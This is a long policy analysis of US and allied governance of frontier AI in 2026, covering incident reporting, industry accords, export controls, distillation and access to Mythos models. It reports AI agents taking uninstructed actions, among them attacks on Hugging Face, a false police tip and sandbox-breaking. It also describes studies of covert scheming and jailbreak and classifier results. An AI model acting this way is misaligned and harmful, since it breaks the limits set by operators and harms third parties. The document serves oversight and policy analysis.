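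The new arrangement reduces the centre's independence less than critics suggest, because White House officials could already remove its director and stop its reports. Outsiders would see gains such as a larger budget or a permanent director, but they would not know if officials had softened an unpublished finding. Going back to publishing results would answer much of the criticism, even if the staff kept reporting to the White House.

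### The NSA's centre and the Treasury's clearinghouse

The NSA's specialist unit, the Super Intelligence Security Center, appears to be the agency's AI Security Center under a new name, since the NSA was issuing guidance through a body with the initials AISC in May 2025. The centre helped write the October practices and is one of the two bodies developers can report incidents to. It is unclear whether it also runs the classified hacking test.

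The NSA wants secure American networks, but it also collects flaws for use against foreign ones. These aims can conflict when a model being tested finds an unknown flaw in a widely used router. The agency could tell the manufacturer, which would protect every owner of the router, or keep the flaw secret for its own operations, which may give it useful intelligence until somebody else finds the flaw.

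The Treasury-led vulnerability clearinghouse handles software flaws after models find them. If three developers' models find the same bug in a bank's software, somebody should combine the reports, tell the right supplier and make sure the patch reaches the banks. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the clearinghouse had the same structure in the May draft of the order as in the final text. The administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30 but kept this structure, perhaps because companies have little reason to object to getting help with patching.

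The clearinghouse could make it easier to judge whether a model is safe to release, though it doesn't make that judgement itself. A model that finds a thousand flaws is less dangerous if suppliers can fix most of them before the public gets the model. To take this into account, whoever reviews the model would need to know how quickly suppliers are issuing patches.

### Incidents during training and testing

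On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, which are the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas it might be the target of an ordinary cyberattack, as National Law Review explains.

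The July attack on Hugging Face fits the definition of a control incident because nobody told OpenAI's agents to carry it out. A criminal who jailbreaks Fable 5 and asks for an attack tool doesn't cause a control incident, because the model is following someone's instructions. The same applies if an attacker hides instructions in a web page that an agent reads. A control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. The Associated Press mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which might count if no one told it to do so.

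The practices follow the order of an incident:

- Before a run, developers limit what agents can reach and test those limits. They start only if senior leaders accept the risk.
- During the run, they watch for unexpected activity and check that the monitoring itself works.
- If something goes wrong, they shut it down and keep the evidence.
- Before restarting, they confirm that the controls work again.
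- Afterwards, they tell the affected parties and the government, and share details with the public where appropriate.

Developers should also report near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents. According to The Vanguard USA, any legal duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA still applies, but developers report an agent's behaviour voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA's centre. Testers could use these reports to find patterns across developers that they can't find from a single evaluation. If four developers had each seen an agent get round the same kind of control, CAISSI could check whether the next model does the same.

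Reporting only helps if the developer notices the incident, and OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face. Incidents are also difficult to investigate. In November NIST published findings from a May workshop with more than 400 participants, who pointed out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that ordinary network monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour. It could therefore be hard to establish whether an agent acted on its own or followed a hidden instruction, and the definition depends on that distinction.

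A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill presumably wouldn't cover a developer that didn't sell to the military, even if its models were just as capable.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks, and on 3 December they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the promises, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates.

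| Promise | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Announce a process by 31 December 2026. Have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
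| An independent board committee that receives the reports | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore comes a month before the deadline for minimum standards. That may be harmless, since a good auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be checking its own work. None of the dates is a deadline for finishing an audit, and none of the four promises requires a company to publish one.

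The Accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and creates no certification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would have kept the promise. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

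The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which would make audits easier to compare. But competitors who agree on how to develop their products may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The companies might prefer the government to set the standards, and they acknowledged in the Accord that it may make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law. California laws signed in October already create a process for validating AI auditors.

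### The evaluators OpenAI chose

In November OpenAI named four organisations that would examine its models and safety work from inside the company, and linked the arrangement to the Accord. California sued OpenAI the same week, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

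Depending on the task, the evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the researchers responsible. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

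Apollo and METR come closest to providing what the Accord calls for, an independent check on whether a company's controls and monitoring work. Goodfire is more like a specialist contractor, and its work, though no less useful, should not count as an audit.

OpenAI's evaluators will mostly examine whether a model might misbehave. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, measures how well a model can hack or help to build a weapon. Government testers have concentrated on what a malicious user could do with a model, so the two kinds of work complement each other. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, nonetheless asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit the access of an evaluator it hires or end the contract. It can also withdraw from CAISSI's voluntary agreements, but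 officials would notice, and after June a developer might worry about how they would respond.

### Who settles a disagreement?

The Super Intelligence Force is the body most likely to coordinate this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*; Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Its leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

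The Force's report would be due on 1 February 2027 if its 120-day deadline runs from the announcement. It will cover standards for advanced models and AI risks in areas such as finance, energy and water. The Force will also reportedly consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The president has asked his science and technology advisers for a separate report on AI risks.

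Many of the bodies already share tasks:

| Task | Who is involved | What they might disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Testing hacking ability and safeguards | NSA, CAISSI | Whether a model is ready for release |
| Receiving incident reports | CISA, CAISSI, the NSA's centre | How serious an incident is and what to publish |
| Handling software flaws | The Treasury's clearinghouse, CISA, NSA | Whether to fix a flaw at once |
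| Talking to developers | CAISSI, the FBI, Clayton's intelligence office, the Force | Who speaks for the government |
| Advising the president on risk | The Force, the science and technology advisers | Which risks come first |

Some overlap is useful because if CAISSI and the NSA test a model separately, one may catch what the other missed. Overlap in dealing with developers is harder to defend. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the June memorandum on AI for national security told the FBI and the intelligence office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. A developer could then get different advice from several officials who each believe they represent the government.

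The Justice Department has at least dealt with this problem internally. One job of its Super Intelligence Task Force is to keep separate investigations from conflicting, and it can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation and before they seek charges. The task force is also the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. No comparable procedure is known to exist between departments.

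Each department decides how to use its own powers. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, the Commerce Department can impose export controls without the others' consent, and the Department of War chooses which suppliers to exclude. The president can overrule the departments, but the Super Intelligence Force has no announced power to do so. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the Force will consider how to improve the response to incidents under existing authorities. Disagreements will therefore probably go, as they did in June, to Wiles and the president, who will settle them without having run the tests themselves.

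Officials could find a danger in a model and have no clear way to act on it. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, but the model scores below the threshold on the NSA's hacking test. The model isn't covered, so the order's review doesn't apply. CAISI can warn the developer, which might well listen. If the developer doesn't, CAISI can ask the Commerce Secretary to send an export letter, but that would restrict foreigners and leave Americans free to use the model.

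Clayton has pointed to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to lead, and the Federal Reserve as examples for governing AI. Both employ many examiners and can punish firms that break the rules. CAISSI has no comparable staff and cannot punish firms. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Without a law, a later president could abolish the Force or change which agency has the final say.

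## When does a decision about access become a matter between states?

Most decisions about access concern a company and its customers, but the June order against Anthropic sorted people by nationality and so affected users in every other country. Vincent Carchidi's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, published by Forecast International, compares it with the chip controls of October 2022, which the Biden administration aimed at Chinese firms while letting wider trade continue. The June order treated a Canadian programmer and a Chinese officer alike. Carchidi adds that if officials acted mainly out of hostility towards Anthropic, the order was familiar domestic politics and we can learn little from it about power between countries.

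### Four marks

The following test is this reference's own, and no court or government uses it. A decision about access becomes a matter between states when it has four marks:

1. The capability has military or intelligence value.
2. The decision divides people by nationality or territory.
3. The people it excludes have no close substitute.
4. A government directs the decision, or other governments have good reason to believe that one does.

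If all four marks are present, foreign governments will probably treat the decision as an act of state, whoever announced it. A decision with two or three marks could become an act of state if circumstances change. The fourth mark includes belief because a foreign ministry responds to what it thinks happened. It requires good reason for that belief because otherwise any government could turn a product launch into a diplomatic incident by complaining about it.

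| Decision | Military value | Divides by nationality or territory | No close substitute | Government direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls, early 1990s | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Passes |
| The same controls by 1999 | Yes | Yes | No, many substitutes | Yes | Falls short |
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | Slight | No | For about six months | No | Fails |
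| OpenAI's late release of a voice feature in the EU, 2024 | No | Yes | No, many substitutes | No | Fails |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | Some | Yes | Partly | None known | Borderline |
| The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Passes |

The third mark is the least certain for the June order. Anthropic showed that weaker models could do what the reported bypass had unlocked, but that does not establish that they could replace Mythos 5.

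### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Software companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for most foreigners. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key faced about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many in the American version. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger machines.

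Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A district judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed by two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

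*Bernstein v. United States* did not settle whether export controls on source code violate the First Amendment, though people often cite it as if it did. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's 1999 opinion later that year when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the full court never ruled. In *Junger v. Daley*, also in 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules violated the amendment.

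Even the withdrawn opinion would not help a model developer much. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and it expressly excluded object code, which model weights resemble more closely. In any case, a foreign customer would have to sue over the model's answers rather than its weights.

The encryption case is more useful as a lesson about substitutes. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. By then the controls mostly cost American companies sales, since a German bank that couldn't buy strong encryption from California could buy it elsewhere. The controls did give intelligence agencies some years in which much of the world's ordinary traffic was easier to read.

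The weak versions also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many websites, including American ones, into using export-grade keys. If a government insists on a weaker version for foreigners, its own citizens may later end up relying on it.

Frontier models are harder to reproduce than encryption software, which a competent programmer could write from a published paper. Building a frontier model takes enormous computing power and skilled staff, so substitutes take longer to appear. But once somebody publishes a model's weights, they spread as easily as encryption software.

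### Three decisions by companies

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early model that wrote fairly convincing text. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The dispute was among researchers, about publication. No government was involved, and OpenAI withheld the model from Americans and foreigners alike. GPT-2 had little military value, though governments might have wanted it for propaganda. The case is also an early example of how long withholding a model can stay effective. Two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model in August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement.

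OpenAI's delay in bringing a new ChatGPT voice mode to the EU was clearly not a matter between states. The company released it to paying users in September 2024 but not in the EU until about a month later, probably because of European rules. The delay divided users by territory and annoyed some of them, but a voice assistant has no particular military value, Europeans had plenty of alternatives, and if any government caused the delay, it was their own.

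Anthropic's decision of September 2025 is a harder case. The company already refused to serve customers in China. It then barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported countries such as China. A Singapore start-up 60% owned by a Beijing firm would lose access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help China's intelligence services. Amodei later put the cost at several hundred million dollars in revenue.

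The ban clearly has the second mark. It arguably has the first too, because in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Substitutes for Claude existed but were not as good. Within days of the ban, Zhipu, a Beijing developer, invited Claude's customers to switch to its own model.

No government is known to have ordered the ban. Officials in Beijing could have suspected a US order, since Anthropic had signed an agreement with the US defence department two months earlier and justified the ban on national security grounds. That suspicion became less plausible in February 2026, when the same department tried to force Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. The ban is best seen as a private policy that would become a matter between states if Washington required it. A company's rule can also make it easier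 for a government to introduce one, because the ownership checks that officials would need already exist.

### Control of a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* why control over a service can give a state power over others. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user wants to join where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

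Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, after American pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil.

A model served over the internet fits the chokepoint half of this quite well. On 12 June, service was lost less than five hours after the letter arrived. Customers can't avoid the US government by moving to another American developer, because it has authority over all of them. But a model fits less well in one respect. SWIFT could disconnect Iranian banks and keep serving everyone else, while Anthropic had to cut off Americans too. A government can use a chokepoint selectively only if the company knows who its customers are,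 so stricter identity checks, which help against criminals, would also make it easier to exclude people by nationality.

The panopticon effect is possible but less well documented. Customers send a developer their code, contracts and plans. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days and has promised to report malicious activity to the government. There is no public evidence that US agencies read foreign customers' requests on a large scale, but a foreign ministry deciding whether to use the model would reasonably plan for that possibility.

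Models are also a weaker hub than SWIFT because their users don't need each other. A bank that leaves SWIFT can't reach most other banks, while a software company that leaves Claude loses some quality and must redo some work. The power therefore lasts only while the available substitutes are clearly worse, so the third mark matters most. Advanced chips may be a firmer chokepoint because they can't be downloaded. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

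### Copying a model by asking it questions

American developers say that Chinese competitors narrow the gap by training on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. If so, refusing access to a model can slow competitors' progress as well as prevent immediate uses of the model.

Anthropic published the most detailed accusation in February 2026. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, few enough to pass for a busy programmer's use. Anthropic said it had identified the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. OpenAI told a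 House committee the same month that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to bypass its access limits.

These claims are plausible, but outsiders can't check them without the account records, and both companies wanted stricter policy towards China. The claims also don't establish how much the copying helped. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. A small set of well-chosen answers can still teach a model a lot, particularly about how to reason through a problem. Comparing one of these models with a version trained without Claude's answers would settle the question, but only the Chinese developers could do that, and nobody has published such a test.

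When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the R1 model in September 2025, the company said it had not deliberately trained on answers from OpenAI's models, though the web pages it had collected included text written by them. That explanation is reasonable for a model trained on the open web, but it doesn't address the later allegation about fraudulent accounts.

The Chinese government has dismissed the American measures more broadly. On 1 December its commerce ministry complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned a Chinese AI start-up and its investors over alleged theft of trade secrets "without any factual basis" (translated from UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*). The ministry named neither the company nor the secrets, so its statement does not show whether the case involved distillation. It also described the new limits on remote computing as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI and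 interfere in China's dealings with other countries.

### China's own controls

China also restricts who gets its technology. Since 2020 its list of restricted exports has included some AI technology, such as algorithms that recommend content to individual users, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with export law. Since 2023 developers have needed a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This pre-release review mainly concerns political content and doesn't cover services offered only abroad.

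By July 2026, none of this had stopped Chinese developers from publishing the weights of leading models. Their government may see an advantage in this, because a company that can run a good Chinese model on its own machines is less exposed to an American order like the one in June. But Beijing can't withdraw those models either, so it gives up a chokepoint of its own. A Chinese ban on publishing weights would have the second and fourth marks at once, and the first if the models it covered were good at hacking. Whether foreigners had a close substitute would then depend on American developers.

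### How long can withholding a model matter?

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Withholding an American model can therefore keep its hacking ability from other states for roughly that long at most. After that, anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model with similar ability.

The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 takes some of this time. Suppose that the government reviews a new model while outside defenders wait for it, and call the time between their getting the model and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model the head start. The calculation needs several assumptions:

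- The lag runs from one model's release to the other's, and is 122 days (4 months) or 213 days (7 months).
- Test scores reflect what the models can do in real attacks.
- The lag does not change during the period.
- The review delays the release to partners by its full length.

If *L* is the lag, *R* the delay and *s* the share of the delay that also holds up the Chinese developer, the head start is *L* − *R*(1 − *s*). The share is 0 if the Chinese developer works independently, because its model arrives on the same day regardless of the delay. It is 1 if the developer can't make progress until it can distill the American model. The last two columns give the head start in days for the shorter and longer lag.

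| Delay | Share passed on to the Chinese developer | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 122 | 213 |
| 30 days | None | 92 | 183 |
| 30 days | Half | 107 | 198 |
| 30 days | All | 122 | 213 |
| 90 days | None | 32 | 123 |
| 90 days | Half | 77 | 168 |

In the worst case, a 30-day review therefore uses between 14% and 25% of the defenders' head start. The 90-day review in the earlier draft of the order would have used between 42% and 74%, so the administration had a good security reason to shorten it, apart from what companies wanted. If distillation matters as much as American developers claim, defenders lose less of their head start to the review, because it also delays the distilled copy.

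The last assumption is probably too pessimistic. If the company would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway, the review adds little or no delay. US agencies also lose nothing from the review, since only they and the developer have the model during it.

The same lag limits what a developer can achieve alone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, a comparable one would have been due between early August and early November. This is a projection, not evidence that one appeared, and an unusually large advance like Mythos Preview may take longer to match. But a hospital that is slow to install patches could easily fail to install them in that time.

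The lag may also change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in developing its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, China was years behind in chips but only months behind in models, at least on cyber tasks. Distillation, rented computing power, American chips and good research could all help explain the difference. The November limits on remote access are meant to cut off the rented computing power, and a later UK AISI estimate of the lag would be a fair test of whether they did.

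Withholding a model can matter for longer when a state needs more than a particular capability. An intelligence service might want to run thousands of copies at once, which takes chips as well as weights, or it might want the best model available because its target already defends itself with an earlier one. An ordinary criminal can usually make do with the older model.

### The incident channel

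The United States and China have started to discuss AI directly, but so far they have mostly discussed accidents. Their first AI dialogue took place during trade talks in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

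The dialogue's second round was due in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November, but no known reports confirm that it took place. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. No public report describes an alert sent through the channel.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff their planned AI incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country. He told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then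 agree on a threshold for telling each other.

The US doesn't meet his first condition, because developers report their agents' behaviour to it voluntarily. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, Chinese officials would probably have known before American officials did, and would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. A channel would help most at that point, provided the American official who answered could quickly find out from OpenAI what had happened. Chinese officials would also have to believe the answer, which is harder when American officials allege that Chinese models are used in cyberattacks.

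Bessent hopes to go further, and said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue doesn't mention such an exchange. The American side would also have to decide what it can share, since its hacking test and the rules of its review are secret. General methods, such as how to test whether an agent can escape a closed environment, would be easier to exchange than test questions or results.

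Bessent also reported that in Shenzhen the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement could still be a useful statement of intent, but it concerns how each military uses its models and doesn't restrict who may have them.

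The announced plans for the dialogue don't cover exclusion from models or chips, which the two governments disagree about most. China's commerce ministry raised it publicly on 1 December, saying that American restrictions departed from what the two presidents had agreed. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so the officials who negotiate tariffs could also bargain over access. Beijing might welcome that. An American official who regards a frontier model as a weapon would find it much harder to accept, because a restriction that Washington can trade for soybean purchases is difficult to defend to anyone else as a security measure.

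## What does American control over access mean for allied countries?

The June export order made no exception for allies, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a British bank just as it did for a Russian one. Most allied users could keep using slightly older models, because Anthropic continued to sell the rest of its range. The government of Alberta, for example, has used Claude Opus and Sonnet since 2025 to look for flaws in its systems, and the order covered neither. Allies were at a greater disadvantage with Mythos, the line with fewer safeguards that banks and security agencies wanted for checking their own software. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and in September Anthropic launched its successor, Mythos 5.1, for American organisations only.

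### Who got Mythos, and who decided

| When (2026) | Who outside the US | Model | Who decided, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | UK AISI | Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Japan's government and several of its financial institutions, among about 150 new organisations in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview | Anthropic, after Japan had also asked Washington |
| Before 9 June | UK AISI | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic |
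| By 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after months of talks |
| Early September | Nobody | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, reportedly following a White House request |
| Before the November launch | UK AISI | The model behind Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, after Washington reportedly dropped the request |

Japan's three largest banks sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model from the US government as well as from the company. MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, and the American side signalled that it was favourable to giving them access, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The banks saw access as something Washington could grant, even though Anthropic owned the model and no export order existed yet. Three weeks later, Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities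 Newly Given Mythos Access* quoted Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, as "very grateful".

European officials worried about banks that didn't have Anthropic's Mythos model. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic*, a Romanian report from April, cites a source who expected European and British banks to get Mythos within days or weeks, after security checks. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have it, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. Those aims conflict, since each additional user increases the risk of a leak.

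The order of 12 June covered Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, so the organisations added on 2 June presumably kept access to the older model. By 30 June the controls had been lifted, but these organisations were still waiting for Mythos 5 while Anthropic coordinated with the government over when its international partners could have it. No published rule blocked their access any longer, so they had no rule to read or challenge.

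ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited longest for access. Anthropic offered it access in late May, and they then argued for months over its type and scope while the American restrictions were imposed and lifted. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported on 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, that the agency was testing Mythos 5 but would not get Mythos 5.1. UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that estimate held, ENISA waited about as long for Mythos as it would have waited for a comparable open-weight model.

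In October, Anthropic replaced Project Glasswing's invitations with applications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), verified security teams can apply for one of three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how results varied by level of access when Anthropic tested another model, Opus 5.5, on ten multi-stage hacking challenges with five attempts at each. With the public safeguards, classifiers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the lowest tier, Defense Access, classifiers interrupted 46 attempts and the other 4 succeeded. Under the middle tier, Red Team Access, classifiers interrupted none and 34 attempts succeeded.

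The top tier is for organisations that test power grids, telephone networks, transfers between banks and government networks. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. A French grid operator that wants to test its own control systems by attacking them would therefore probably need US officials not to object. Governments care most about protecting these systems, and this is the tier where a foreign government has the most say over access.

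### The request to let Americans test first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The White House did not immediately comment (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*), but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, so it is fairly solid (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Publicly, the British government said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with Washington and the companies.

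UK AISI's experience that month only partly fits the official's description. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. American officials had reviewed Astra too, so a rule that they go first could have applied without excluding the British. By contrast, Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model that UK AISI had not evaluated before release. On 10 September, the institute still didn't have the model, although American organisations did. A restriction by nationality explains that difference better than a queue for testing, and on the four marks set out above, the restriction looks like a matter between states.

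Securing American systems first is sensible, since a model that finds flaws in a common router will find them in American networks too. But that aim better justifies delaying a launch to hundreds of foreign companies than withholding the model from a small team of British government testers who had handled its predecessors. The American request had no known legal force, but Anthropic's arrangement with Britain was also voluntary. The Commerce Department had forced the company's two newest models off the market in June, so it isn't surprising that Anthropic put the American request first.

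The administration dropped the request within weeks, the Telegraph reported on 11 October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, and he said in a speech the next day that Britain had been working with Washington to keep its access. The best evidence of a change came in November, when Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) listed UK AISI among the outside bodies that had tested the new model before release.

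Britain has regained access, but neither government is known to have published any terms, so Britain has no public commitment to cite if it loses access again. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

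### What British testing adds, and what a delay costs

According to the AI Security Institute, the American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic then let researchers from both institutes examine models, classifiers and training data, CyberScoop reported. NIST, the American institute's parent body, says the joint work led to concrete security improvements at both companies. British testers have therefore helped make these companies' products safer for American users.

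UK AISI's results matter more now that officials have told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments. The British institute produced much of the public evidence on how well Mythos Preview hacks and how far open-weight models trail. Its first trends report found that the length of some cyber tasks models can finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). If only Americans test a model before launch, the public may get no government findings about it until customers have it.

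Even a modest delay could prevent British testers from examining a model before release. Suppose a developer gives US officials a model on 2 October and plans to supply its first partners on 1 November. If British testers have to wait until the American review is over, they start on launch day, whereas a ten-day wait would still leave them twenty days for testing. UK AISI found its first jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, so the British would lose little from a short delay, but a full month would remove nearly everything they can contribute before launch.

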